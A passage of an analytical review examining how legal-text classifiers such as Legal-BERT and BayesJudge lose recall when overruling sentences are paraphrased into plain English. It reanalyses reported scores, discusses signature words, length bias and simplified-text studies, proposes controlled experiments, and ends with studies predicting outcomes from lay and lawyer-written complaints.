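For the main rewording test, Azam and colleagues trained each model on 80% of the original sentences and paraphrased only the remaining 20%. They wanted to know how the models would handle the non-technical language of complainants and litigants.

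For the paraphraser, Azam and colleagues cite humarin's *chatgpt paraphraser on T5 base*, a small language model by Vladimir Vorobev and Maxim Kuznetsov. They trained it to imitate ChatGPT's paraphrases of Quora questions, passages from a reading-comprehension dataset and CNN news stories, none of which is a source of legal text. One sample output on the model's page changes the date of an album's mixing from October to "between October and September". Azam and colleagues also mention limits on their use of OpenAI's service, so ChatGPT itself may have written some of the paraphrases.

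The table gives each score before and after paraphrasing. Precision is the share of sentences the classifier labels "overruling" that do overrule a case. Recall is the share of overruling sentences that the classifier finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, baseline | 0.965 → 0.803 | 0.971 → 0.929 | 0.959 → 0.707 | 0.040 → 0.152 |
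| Legal-BERT, baseline | 0.973 → 0.836 | 0.973 → 0.983 | 0.979 → 0.727 | 0.023 → 0.125 |
| Custom Legal-BERT, baseline | 0.968 → 0.856 | 0.975 → 0.941 | 0.962 → 0.785 | 0.027 → 0.116 |
| Legal-RoBERTa, baseline | 0.878 → 0.552 | 0.987 → 0.959 | 0.789 → 0.388 | 0.104 → 0.288 |
| BERT, BayesJudge | 0.965 → 0.875 | 0.959 → 0.934 | 0.971 → 0.822 | 0.032 → 0.112 |
| Legal-BERT, BayesJudge | 0.979 → 0.911 | 0.983 → 0.909 | 0.975 → 0.913 | 0.022 → 0.073 |
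| Custom Legal-BERT, BayesJudge | 0.973 → 0.861 | 0.987 → 0.959 | 0.959 → 0.780 | 0.024 → 0.115 |
| Legal-RoBERTa, BayesJudge | 0.919 → 0.799 | 0.977 → 0.869 | 0.868 → 0.740 | 0.047 → 0.164 |

All eight versions got worse, and for most of them nearly all the loss was in recall. The scores fit a test set of 480 sentences, 242 of them overruling, so the error counts can be estimated. Baseline Legal-BERT missed about 5 of the 242 overruling sentences in their original wording and 66 after paraphrasing. It wrongly labelled only 3 of the 238 other sentences as overruling after paraphrasing. Baseline Legal-RoBERTa missed 51 overruling sentences before paraphrasing and 148 after, which is more than half.

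The way Casetext built the dataset probably explains much of this pattern. A paraphrase can easily remove the word "overrule", but it is unlikely to make a sentence about a syringe look like an overruling.

The paper doesn't report how often paraphrasing changed the predicted label, but its counts give a range. Baseline Legal-BERT missed 61 more overruling sentences after paraphrasing, so at least 61 predictions changed. It made about 13 errors before and 69 after, so at most 82 could have changed. That puts its change rate between about 13% and 17%. For the BayesJudge version, the range is about 7% to 11%.

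Sampling error does not explain a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval for baseline Legal-BERT's recall on paraphrased sentences is about 0.67 to 0.78, far below its recall of 0.979 on the originals. Small differences between models are less reliable. Azam and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation and say they report means, but almost all of the scores correspond to whole numbers of sentences in a single test set. On the paraphrased sentences, the baseline and BayesJudge versions of Custom Legal-BERT missed 52 and 53 overrulings, which is no evidence that either is more robust.

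### How much the kernel and the prior helped

For Legal-BERT, the additions did seem to make a difference. The BayesJudge version missed 21 overruling sentences after paraphrasing, compared with 66 for the baseline, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 22. Part of its advantage may come from a greater tendency to label sentences "overruling", which helps when half the test sentences overrule something.

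In practice, very few sentences overrule a case. Suppose a firm searches 100,000 plainly worded sentences, 100 of which do, and the error rates from the experiment hold. Baseline Legal-BERT would find about 73 of the 100 and raise about 1,300 false alarms. The BayesJudge version would find about 91 and raise about 9,200. A firm might well prefer the baseline, despite its lower F1 in the experiment, because it raises far fewer false alarms.

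The Brier score for the BayesJudge version of Legal-BERT also rose, from 0.022 to 0.073, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 91.1%. The baseline's Brier score rose more, from 0.023 to 0.125. These averages alone don't measure how sure the models were when they were wrong.

The researchers repeated the test with models given only fifteen training examples, and here F1 could be misleading. Baseline Legal-BERT labelled about 413 of the 480 original sentences as overruling, for an F1 of 0.732. After paraphrasing, it labelled only about 249 that way, but its F1 was almost unchanged at 0.737. Its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.1% because it wrongly labelled far fewer sentences as overruling. If the same trained model scored both versions, at least 164 labels, or about a third, must have changed. Legal-RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.670 on both versions because it labelled every sentence as overruling.

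### Whether the paraphrases still overrule anything

Azam and colleagues kept the original labels for the paraphrased sentences and do not mention having lawyers check that the labels still applied. Their examples give some reason to doubt that they did. In one, a court approves the decision of one district court and decides to "disapprove the decisions of the fourth district", which the dataset labels as overruling. In the paraphrase, the court merely disagrees with the fourth district. A court can disagree with another court of the same rank without affecting its decisions, so a lawyer who saw only the paraphrase might reasonably label it "not overruling".

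Another sentence overrules an opinion called *Huffman* "to the extent that" it conflicts with the new decision. The researchers suggest that in everyday language this might be "In case where Huffman opinion disagrees with this, hereby we don't accept it." The original overrules only the conflicting part of *Huffman*, while the plain version seems to reject the whole opinion if there is any conflict. "Don't accept" is also less definite than "overrule".

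If the paraphraser often weakened sentences in this way, some of the apparent errors were correct answers, but it would have had to do so very often to explain the whole drop. Even if 30 of the 242 overruling sentences had lost their legal effect and baseline Legal-BERT had rejected all 30, the model would still have missed 36 others, compared with 5 before paraphrasing. The BayesJudge version of the same model recognised at least 45 of the paraphrases that the baseline missed, which suggests many of them still contained usable evidence of an overruling.

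It is less clear that plainness caused the drop, because Azam and colleagues did not test a paraphrase in ordinary judicial language. The models might have done nearly as badly after any rewording. They call the paraphrases simple but don't measure their vocabulary or sentence length. The result also comes from only one dataset. They trained the same models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights but did not paraphrase those because of limited resources.

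### Rewriting uncertain sentences in legal language

The other experiment went in the opposite direction. Azam and colleagues found that most of the mistakes made by Custom Legal-BERT, apparently the version with fifteen training examples, had probabilities near the middle of the range. They describe the model as uncertain between 0.45 and 0.55, and also consider a wider band from 0.3 to 0.7. They don't say which band the sentences they rewrote came from, or how many they rewrote.

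They called these uncertain sentences "Simple Text" and had ChatGPT rewrite them in two ways. The prompt for "Advanced Legal Text" was "Improve the vocabulary of the passage in Legal Terms". The prompt for "Extended Legal Text" was "Write the passage fully advanced in legal terms and extend the sentences". The classifier then labelled the new versions.

The paper's worked example is a sentence in which the state argues that a suspect's second statement, made after the Miranda warnings, was admissible because there is no evidence that police used the tactic the US Supreme Court ruled against in *Missouri v. Seibert* (2004). In that tactic, police question a suspect and obtain a confession before giving the warnings about the right to silence, then have the suspect repeat the confession afterwards. The sentence reports an argument and does not overrule anything, but the classifier labelled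 it "overruling".

In the advanced version, the state "contends" rather than "argues", "no evidence" becomes "an absence of evidence", and the statement "should be deemed admissible". The extended version adds that the tactic "purportedly" violates *Seibert* and that the statement should be admissible "in accordance with established legal principles". The classifier correctly labelled both versions "not overruling".

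The "simple" version is already legal prose that names a precedent, mentions Miranda warnings and discusses admissibility, so the example compares one kind of legal writing with a more elaborate kind. The extended version also changes the content. The original presupposes that the tactic violates *Seibert*, whereas the extended version makes this uncertain with "purportedly" and adds an appeal to established principles. Neither change affects the correct label, because none of the three versions overrules a case. But a prompt that asks for stronger legal vocabulary could also turn "we reject *Harlow*" into "we overrule *Harlow*". The classifier might then give the expected label only because ChatGPT's rewording had resolved an open legal question.

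Azam and colleagues report that accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose by 20% with the advanced text and 27% with the extended text, and that the Brier score fell. They don't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If the classifier initially labelled half of these sentences correctly, a gain of 27 points would bring accuracy to 77%, but a relative gain of 27% would bring it only to 63.5%. The reported gains also apply only to the uncertain sentences. If 48 of the 480 test sentences were uncertain, a gain of 27 points on those would raise overall accuracy by only 2.7 points.

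The researchers attribute the gain to the model's pretraining on legal text, which they say makes it more confident and more accurate when a sentence contains more legal terms. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why the extra terms should favour the *correct* label. Both kinds of sentence in the dataset come from case law, and words such as "contends" and "deemed" have no obvious connection with either label.

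### Why rewriting borderline sentences can raise accuracy by itself

A classifier's probability depends partly on a sentence's meaning and partly on incidental phrasing. Some sentences score near 0.5 because they are hard to classify in any wording, and others because their current wording is awkward. Rewording the awkward sentences can move their scores away from 0.5 through regression to the mean, whether or not the new wording contains more legal terms.

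An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a classifier is sure about 900 of 1,000 sentences and gets 95% of those right. It is unsure about the other 100 and gets half of them right. Of these 100, 40 are hard in any wording and 60 are only awkwardly worded. A neutral paraphraser then rewords all 1,000 sentences, making the 60 awkward ones clear and 60 of the clear ones awkward.

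| Group of sentences | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, awkward wording becomes clear | 60 | 30 | 57 |
| Unsure, hard in any wording | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sure, clear wording becomes awkward | 60 | 57 | 30 |
| Sure, wording stays clear | 840 | 798 | 798 |
| All sentences | 1,000 | 905 | 905 |

Overall accuracy is 90.5% both before and after paraphrasing. But on the 100 unsure sentences alone, the number of correct labels rises from 50 to 77, a gain of 27 points. These numbers were chosen to match the larger of the reported gains, so they don't prove that this is what happened, but they show that a gain of this size can occur without any benefit from legal vocabulary.

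The effect could have an even simpler explanation. According to Azam and colleagues, the model tended to be wrong about sentences in its uncertain range. If it labelled only 40 of 100 such sentences correctly, replacing its labels with coin tosses would raise the expected number of correct labels to 50.

Rewriting only the uncertain sentences may still be useful. In the invented example, leaving the 900 other sentences alone would raise overall accuracy to 93.2%. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) tested this approach on sentiment classification, using an LLM to reword either every input or only the uncertain ones. BERT's performance improved by 5.12 points when the LLM reworded every input, and by 4.33 points when it reworded only the most uncertain 57%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the uncertain inputs, though the task was unrelated to legal terms.

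Three useful controls are missing from the results Azam and colleagues report. The first is a neutral paraphrase of the same uncertain sentences, at similar length, to test whether legal language adds anything. If this also raised accuracy by 27%, the legal terms would be irrelevant. The second is a legal rewrite of the confident sentences, which would show how many correct labels the method makes wrong. The third is a repeat scoring of the unchanged sentences, because Monte Carlo dropout is random and a probability of 0.49 can become 0.51 without any rewording.

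They acknowledge that BayesJudge tends to become overconfident as training data grows, even when its predictions are wrong. This limits the rewriting method, which can't correct wrong predictions that fall outside the uncertain band. A firm that sent only the uncertain sentences to a lawyer would have the same problem.

### Later work and replication

The same researchers have extended the underlying method. Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024) applied the squared kernel and Beta prior to medical text in *From Uncertainty to Trust*, using datasets that ranged from 100 radiation-oncology cases to 2,330 medical transcriptions. Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2025) again combined Bayesian inference with kernels in *BAKER*, a model for healthcare and law presented at the web search and data mining conference WSDM. The paper's abstract reports significantly better uncertainty estimates than those of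 existing models, but it mentions neither paraphrased test sentences nor legal rewriting, so it adds no evidence on whether the earlier rewording results hold.

No other group appears to have published a replication of either experiment, although the Overruling dataset is available and has become a common test for other kinds of model. *RAFT* (2021) uses it to measure how well models classify text when given a few labelled examples, and Guha and colleagues included it in LegalBench to test prompted models.

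*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests models on entire cases instead of single sentences. The model must identify the earlier decision that a case overruled. For the Supreme Court case *Hohn v. United States* (1998), the answer is *House v. Mayo*. The full opinion may state the overruling more than once, or a model may be able to infer it from the court's reasoning, so changing one sentence could matter less than it did for the BERT-size classifiers. A rewording test on this task would have to paraphrase the whole opinion, which gives the rewriter many more chances to change its legal meaning by accident.

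## Why a trained classifier reacts to wording

Azam and colleagues' classifiers missed many overrulings when the sentences were paraphrased. The paraphrases lacked some of the originals' legal terms, were less like the training sentences, may have differed in length, and in some cases meant something slightly different. Any of these differences could change a label, but each should produce its own pattern of errors. The observed errors best fit the loss of a few words that almost determine the label in this dataset. The other differences may also have contributed, since the experiment did not vary them separately.

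### Signature words

Overruling sentences make up half of the Overruling dataset. According to *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022), they make up less than 1% of the collection the dataset came from. A few words are therefore far more informative in the dataset than in case law as a whole.

As an invented example, suppose that "overrule" or "disapprove" appears in 60% of overruling sentences and 0.5% of randomly chosen ones, because judges also overrule objections and decline to overrule precedents. In a balanced dataset, the probability that a sentence with one of these words is an overruling is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.005), or 99%. If only one sentence in 1,000 overrules a case, the probability is about 11%.

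The same figures show why paraphrasing would lower recall but have little effect on precision. A simple word-based classifier adds up the logarithm of the evidence from each word. The presence of a signature word adds ln(0.6/0.005), or 4.8, and its absence adds ln(0.4/0.995), or −0.9. A paraphrase that removes the word therefore lowers the score by 5.7, which reduces the probability of an overruling from 0.99 to 0.29. Precision hardly changes as long as false alarms stay rare. With 2 false alarms, it is 98% if the classifier finds 90 overrulings and 97% if it finds 60.

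Most models in the overruling experiment showed this pattern. Signature words don't explain why false alarms also rose for the BayesJudge version of Legal-BERT, so something else probably affected that model too.

A classifier can reasonably use the word "overrule" to identify an overruling. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) calls the link between a word and a label genuine if one would expect the word, all else being equal, to help determine the label. In film reviews, "enjoyable" has a genuine link with a positive label, while "spielberg" has a spurious one. By this definition, the link between "overrule" and an overruling is genuine. Relying on the word becomes a problem when the classifier has learned few other cues it can use in its absence.

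*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check whether a classifier relies on phrases that give away the answer. The task was to predict whether individual claims in the UK Employment Tribunal would win, lose or end in some other way, using short summaries of the facts. These summaries were drawn from judgments that the tribunal wrote after deciding the case, so phrases such as "claimant failed to" could give away the result. The best classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases, and an LLM flagged 200 of these as likely giveaways. The researchers then removed the flagged phrases at different stages and measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

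| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, flagged phrases removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

The 200 phrases were enough to achieve most of the score, yet removing them from the test lowered the score by only 1.4 points. So a small set of words can be sufficient for good predictions without being necessary. Likewise, simple keyword rules succeed on the overruling task, which shows that the words are informative, but not that a BERT-size classifier fails without them.

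However, the list of giveaways was rough. Two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. The LLM agreed with one expert on 67% and the other on 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, so it doesn't necessarily reveal who won. If the list missed many real giveaways, the classifier may depend on them more than the small drop suggests.

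### What attribution shows about the overruling classifiers

Attribution methods estimate how much each token contributed to a classifier's output. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, Richard Belew applied one such method, integrated gradients, to four models: BERT, two models that Zheng and colleagues had pretrained on court decisions, and a separate model called Legal-BERT, trained on a wider range of legal text.

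The method compares the real input x with an empty baseline b, which here consists of zeros. It moves from b to x in small steps and measures at each step how sensitive the output F is to each number in the input. The attribution for input number i is then

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x.

Each token is a list of numbers, so the method adds up their attributions to get one score per token.

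Measuring sensitivity only at the real input can understate a word's effect. For example, suppose a classifier has a single input, x, which is 1 if "overrule" is present and 0 if it is absent, and the probability of an overruling is 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 6x)). The word raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.953. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so the sensitivity there, measured as the slope, is only 0.27. Averaging the slope from x = 0 to x = 1 gives about 0.91, the full effect of the word.

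Belew fine-tuned the models for the overruling task on 2,000 sentences and tested them on 400, where all four had an F1 between 0.96 and 0.97. The token scores in a sentence added up to 1.84 and 1.63 on average for the two models pretrained only on legal text, and 0.54 and 0.62 for the two that started from general English. The published scores for individual tokens are mostly close to zero, with "v" often negative and "court" fairly balanced. However, they appear to come from CaseHOLD, a separate task in which a model chooses the correct summary of a court's ruling, so the analysis doesn't show which tokens determine the classification in the overruling task.

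Belew searched the Overruling dataset for 71 phrases from Dunn's study of how judges overrule. "Disapproved" appeared 141 times, compared with 17 for "actually" and 8 for "explicitly reject". The published list of frequent phrases omits "overrule" itself and doesn't separate the counts by label, so it can't show how well each word predicts an overruling. It does suggest that a few formulas are common and the alternatives are rare, which leaves a classifier few examples of the alternatives to learn from.

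One misclassified sentence also suggests that the models react to wording. A court writes "we reject" about a constitutional challenge, and one of the legal models gives the sentence a 0.99 probability of being an overruling. Judges also use "reject" when they overrule, but a single error can't prove that this word caused it. The attribution scores are also limited because they depend on the choice of baseline, and Belew tried only zeros. Removing a word and scoring the sentence again would be a more direct test.

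### Distance from the training text

A classifier may also do worse on a paraphrase because the wording is unlike anything in its training data. A model pretrained on court decisions learns which words tend to occur together in them, and an everyday version of the same ruling may contain few of those combinations.

Tokenisation partly explains why a classifier reacts to wording. BERT's tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and splits other words into pieces. Belew found that it splits "preponderance" into four pieces and "habeas" into three. Zheng and colleagues built a legal vocabulary of 32,000 entries from about 13 million sentences for Custom Legal-BERT, partly to avoid such splits. But tokenisation can't easily explain why plain English hurt performance. A plain version replaces rare legal words with common ones, which BERT's tokeniser usually keeps whole, so tokenisation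 alone should make the sentence easier for ordinary BERT.

In Azam and colleagues' experiment, simple paraphrases lowered F1 by 0.16 for the baseline version of ordinary BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and by 0.11 for Custom Legal-BERT, which was pretrained only on court decisions. This is one small test set, but if distance from the pretraining text were the main cause, ordinary BERT should have had the smallest drop. The errors were also mostly missed overrulings, whereas unfamiliar wording should make both overruling and non-overruling sentences harder to classify.

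Distance from the *fine-tuning* text is harder to rule out. All four models learned the label "overruling" only from judicial sentences, regardless of their pretraining data, so plain sentences were new to them as examples of the task. This explanation overlaps with the one based on signature words, because the words that disappear in a paraphrase are part of what made the training sentences distinctive.

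Azam and colleagues attribute the gain from formal rewriting to legal pretraining. A formal rewrite could replace an unusual phrase with one that is common in court decisions. A tester could measure how familiar the text is to the pretrained model by hiding each word in turn and recording the probability p that the model gives to the hidden word. The average of −ln(p) is lower for more familiar text. A word with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. If formal rewriting brings a sentence closer to real court decisions, this average should fall. It might rise instead, because LLMs can overdo legal language, as Ma and colleagues found with Chinese judgments.

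The explanation also predicts that ordinary BERT will gain less from formal rewriting than a legal model does. Azam and colleagues tested only Custom Legal-BERT, so we can't check this prediction against their results. The difference may be small, because in Zheng and colleagues' tests, legal pretraining with a legal vocabulary raised F1 by 7.2 points on CaseHOLD but by only 1.6 points on the overruling task, compared with a general BERT trained for the same number of steps. The advantage may be larger when labelled examples are scarce, since legal pretraining helped most on CaseHOLD when the models had just one training example.

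### Length

A longer version can change a label in three ways, even if it adds nothing relevant.

The simplest reason a classifier reacts to wording is truncation. BERT-type models accept a limited number of tokens, usually 512, and the software normally cuts off the rest. This is unlikely to affect single sentences from court documents, but it could matter for the long statements of facts in human-rights cases. If a rewriter adds two paragraphs of background at the start, the fact that decides the case may be cut off.

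Extra words can also dilute the decisive ones. "Overrule" is one of 6 words in the short version of *Harlow* and one of 31 in the long version. A classifier that averages the numbers for all the words therefore gives it about a fifth as much weight in the long version. BERT weights tokens by their context, which may prevent this.

Finally, a classifier can learn to use a text's length as a clue to its label. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, encountered this problem in insurance, where files on very costly claims differ in length from ordinary ones. To study it, they removed reviews from an Amazon dataset until every negative review in the training data was longer than about 92 tokens and every positive one was shorter. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to classify reviews as positive or negative.

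The model scored 100% on test reviews with the same pattern of lengths and 0% on reviews with the opposite pattern, compared with about 95% and 94% when trained on the full data. It had learned to classify by length and ignored the content almost completely.

Real datasets are rarely so extreme, so the researchers also tried partial overlap between the lengths of the two classes. At 80% overlap, accuracy was 97% when test lengths followed the training pattern and 77% when that pattern was reversed. At 50% overlap, the figures were 98% and 38%. Each result comes from a single run, but a second set of reviews gave similar results. A moderate difference in length may therefore affect a classifier that scores very well on its own test set.

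Prompted models can pick up the same bias from solved examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that, on one dataset, a length difference of only 3 tokens between the examples for two labels was enough to produce a bias. More examples made the bias stronger, and larger models were not consistently more or less biased.

It is not known whether length affected the overruling results, but anyone with the dataset could compare sentence lengths in the two classes. If overruling sentences tend to be longer, a classifier with a length bias would be more likely to label any lengthened sentence as an overruling. Lengthening sentences would then correct some missed overrulings and create new false alarms.

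### Content that the rewriter adds or drops

Some labels change because the rewriter has changed the evidence for them. "We overrule *Harlow*" might become "We have serious doubts about *Harlow*", which adds a hedge and drops the decision. A rewriter can also remove a hedge by turning "may have been wrongly decided" into "was clearly wrong". In both cases, a changed label may be correct. One of Azam and colleagues' paraphrases, which changes "disapprove" to "disagree", is probably an example.

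Some changes in how certain a text sounds don't affect the correct label. "We hereby overrule *Harlow*" is more emphatic than "We overrule *Harlow*", but both have the same legal effect. Similarly, a customer may describe the same events calmly or indignantly. The tester needs to know whether a hedge casts doubt on a relevant fact or only softens the way someone presents it.

If changed content is what changes the labels, the changed labels should be concentrated among rewrites that lawyers judge to have altered the legal effect. If labels change just as often in rewrites that lawyers accept as equivalent, the classifier is reacting to something else.

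### Evidence from simplified texts

The largest set of results on plainer wording comes from outside law. *Simpler becomes Harder* (Anschütz, Mosca and Groh, 2024) tested classifiers on existing collections of sentences and their simplified versions, which people had written or matched to the originals by hand. It covered ten fine-tuned classifiers for topic, sentiment, emotion, fake news and toxic language in English, German and Italian, as well as GPT-3.5 in English.

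When sentences were simplified, the predicted label changed for about 20% of them on average, and for up to 50% in English. The topic classifier changed more than 30% of its labels in English but only about 10% in Italian. Stronger simplification produced more changes in all three languages. GPT-3.5 also changed more labels at the stronger of the English collection's four simplification levels. It changed far fewer labels than the fine-tuned classifier on fake news, but only slightly fewer on the other tasks.

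The amount of rewriting correlated only weakly with the number of classifiers that changed their label (about 0.34 in each language). In one Italian collection, small edits such as replacing a word changed at least as many labels as restructuring a phrase or sentence did. Both findings suggest that the choice of words matters more than the amount of rewriting, as one would expect if classifiers depend on particular words.

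A mismatch between training and test texts doesn't explain the differences between languages. The Italian sentiment and emotion classifiers were trained on Twitter posts and tested on different material, yet the Italian models changed the fewest labels. The English classifiers changed the most, even though their test texts were news, which suited most of them well. The comparison is crude because the languages also differed in tasks, labels and collections.

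Some of the changed predictions were probably borderline cases. When Anschütz and colleagues ignored shifts of a single step on the five-step sentiment scale, the change rate fell by more than 20 percentage points. Replacing names with a placeholder made predictions change less often in emotion and fake news classification but more often in topic classification, so the classifiers did not all depend on the same kind of word.

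Classifiers may also change their labels because simplification changed the content, which is a serious alternative explanation. The researchers cite earlier work that found factual errors in simplified English texts, and stronger simplifications sometimes leave information out. They did not have people label both the original and simplified texts, and they had no paraphrases at the original reading level. The results show that classifiers often change their labels on simplified text, but not how many of those changes are errors or how many are due to the simpler wording itself.

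### A word-based classifier and prompted models on the same paraphrases

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test, using logs of an AI agent playing a text game. Each log had 30 steps and one deliberately inserted error. To find the faulty step, a simple classifier scored each step separately by its words and word pairs, then chose the one with the highest score. It found the error in all 311 logs.

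For the paraphrase test, an LLM reworded the agent's reasoning at the faulty step in 285 of the logs. As a control, it reworded the preceding step. The rewrites were only slightly longer than the originals. The researchers checked 60 pairs and found 56 equivalent and 4 with minor differences. Differences in length or content can therefore explain little of the result.

| Accuracy on 285 logs | Original | Faulty step reworded | Previous step reworded |
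|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 100.0% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 58.6% | 58.9% | 58.2% |

The classifier lost accuracy mainly when the faulty step was reworded, as expected if it relied on the words there. The average gap between its scores for the correct step and the highest-scoring alternative also shrank by 1.55 from 3.67, although it still chose the correct step in 273 logs. Neither prompted model showed a detectable change in accuracy.

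Xu and Gao also report that the prompted models changed their answers more often than the classifier did. After the faulty step was reworded, GPT-4.1 chose a different step in 44 of the 285 logs (15%) and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46 (16%), while the classifier did so in only 12 (4%). The classifier's accuracy fell because it had been right every time, so any change was an error. The prompted models' gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Rewording the previous step changed almost as many of their answers, so much of the change may be general instability.

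After the researchers deleted recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" and retrained the classifier, it still found 98.4% of the errors. Its largest weights were on common words such as "already", "can" and "so". A tester who removes only the obvious legal terms from sentences in court texts could likewise miss a weaker signal spread over many ordinary words.

Paraphrasing did not affect two fine-tuned Qwen models either. They stayed at 99.6% but had learned a different shortcut, because the agent's reasoning in the original logs stopped at the faulty step. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Passing a paraphrase test therefore doesn't prove that a classifier uses the right evidence, since it may rely on something paraphrasing doesn't change.

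### An experiment that would separate the causes

A tester could apply this kind of control to law by varying one cause at a time in the same court sentences. The core of the experiment would compare four versions of each sentence, with and without a signature word in each of two registers. The versions below all have 12 words, and the scores are invented. Each score is the average log-odds of an overruling, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the classifier's probability.

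| Version | Register | "Overrule" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For these reasons, we now overrule our decision in *Harlow v. Dean*. | Judicial | Present | 4.0 |
| Our decision in *Harlow v. Dean* can no longer stand as authority. | Judicial | Absent | 0.5 |
| We overrule *Harlow v. Dean*, so courts should stop following it now. | Plain | Present | 3.4 |
| *Harlow v. Dean* isn't law any more. Courts should stop following it. | Plain | Absent | 0.1 |

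Removing "overrule" lowers the score by 3.5 in judicial language and 3.3 in plain language, an average of 3.4. Changing the register from judicial to plain lowers it by 0.6 with the word and 0.4 without it, an average of 0.5. With results like these, the tester could attribute most of the drop to the word. The test should also include non-overruling sentences such as "The judge overruled the objection", because a classifier that depends on the word should produce false alarms on them.

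Running the experiment on both ordinary BERT and Legal-BERT, with identical fine-tuning, would test whether pretraining contributes to the register effect. A larger effect in Legal-BERT would suggest that its legal pretraining contributes. If the effect is similar in both models, the fine-tuning sentences are the more likely cause, which could be tested by adding plain-language examples to them.

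To test the effect of length, the tester could add a neutral sentence such as "The parties filed their briefs in March" to every version. If the classifier has learned length as a clue, the scores of overruling and non-overruling sentences should move in the same direction. If the added text dilutes the effect of decisive words, the scores should weaken mainly for sentences that contain them. Truncation should affect the scores only if the text exceeds the token limit and the decisive words are in the part that is cut off.

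Blind labelling by lawyers would separate rewordings that change the content from classifier errors. Comparing sentences that differ only by a single hedge would then show whether the classifier's output changes when, and only when, the legal effect does.

The tester could also retrain the classifier with the signature words hidden, as Watson and colleagues did with their giveaway phrases. If it then recognised more of the versions without "overrule", the training sentences must have contained other useful evidence that the original classifier had not used. If it did no better, the dataset may have too few overrulings worded differently to learn from.

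## Lay people's accounts and lawyers' accounts

In the overruling experiments, the classifiers learned from sentences written by judges, and a paraphrasing program produced the plainer versions. A court or advice service may instead use a classifier on an account by someone without a lawyer (a "pro se litigant" in American courts, a "litigant in person" in English ones). Such an account differs from a lawyer's in register, and often in which facts it includes and where they appear. Any of these differences could cause a classifier to do badly on it.

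### Predicting decisions from complainants' own words

*Judges Are from Mars, Pro Se Litigants Are from Venus* (Branting, Balhana and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test on real lay accounts, which went badly. The researchers tried to predict which of 5,842 complaints of attorney misconduct a US state's bar association had closed at the first stage. The association investigates a complaint only if it states a plausible case, and it had closed 56% of these at that stage.

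They turned each complaint into counts of its two- to four-word phrases, or into a mix of 250 topics, and tried six learning algorithms. None was a pretrained language model. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of complaints that the algorithm correctly predicted would close or go forward, respectively. FP and FN are the corresponding numbers of wrong predictions. The MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

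| Information given to the algorithm | MCC |
|---|---|
| Phrases in the complaint | 0.023 |
| Topics in the complaint | 0.010 |
| Case metadata, such as earlier complaints against the attorney | 0.116 |
| Metadata and phrases | 0.153 |
| Allegation codes assigned by staff | 0.376 |
| Allegation codes and complaint text | 0.376 |

If the two outcomes are equally common, and so are the two kinds of error, accuracy is (1 + MCC)/2. On those assumptions, accuracy would be about 51% with the phrases and about 69% with the staff's codes.

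Each allegation code stands for a rule that the attorney may have broken. Staff choose the codes after reading the complaint and before anyone decides whether to investigate. So trained readers found something useful in the text that the algorithms missed. The algorithms also reproduced the codes poorly, predicting only one of the ten most common with an MCC above 0.15.

This makes it likely that the complaints contained some useful information, but it doesn't show how much. Choosing the codes may partly amount to predicting the decision, since a reader who sees a serious violation will probably pick a serious code. Branting and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.376 as removing more than a third of the uncertainty, which is generous, because squaring it shows that the codes explain only 14% of the variance in outcomes.

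The researchers offer two explanations for the failure. One is that judges write in a consistent style, which learning algorithms need. The other is that self-represented people seldom know which facts they have to establish. The experiment can't separate the two because nobody rewrote the complaints in legal language. A client might write that an attorney "took my money and did nothing" without mentioning a missed filing deadline, and making that sentence more formal wouldn't add the deadline.

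The task also differs from those in the earlier studies that the researchers use for comparison, which predicted court decisions from judges' statements of fact. Those statements can reveal the result, as in Watson and colleagues' employment tribunal cases. A complainant writes before the case is decided, so predictions would probably have been worse even if every complainant wrote like a judge.

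The algorithms are another reason to treat the result as dated. A method that counts phrases cannot detect that "never called me back" and "ignored my messages" describe the same conduct. A pretrained model would probably detect this, but it couldn't recover a fact that the client left out.

### Complaints that lawyers wrote

Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, later collected about 10,800 complaints from US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. The plaintiffs' lawyers, rather than lay people, wrote the statements of fact. The models had to predict whether the plaintiffs would win, with a settlement counting as a win and an uncontested dismissal as a loss.

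The plaintiffs lost 50.8% of the cases, so always predicting a loss would be right about half the time. The models were right 63–67% of the time, and pretraining on legal text added at most about two percentage points to their accuracy. Human experts were right 53% of the time on a random subset.

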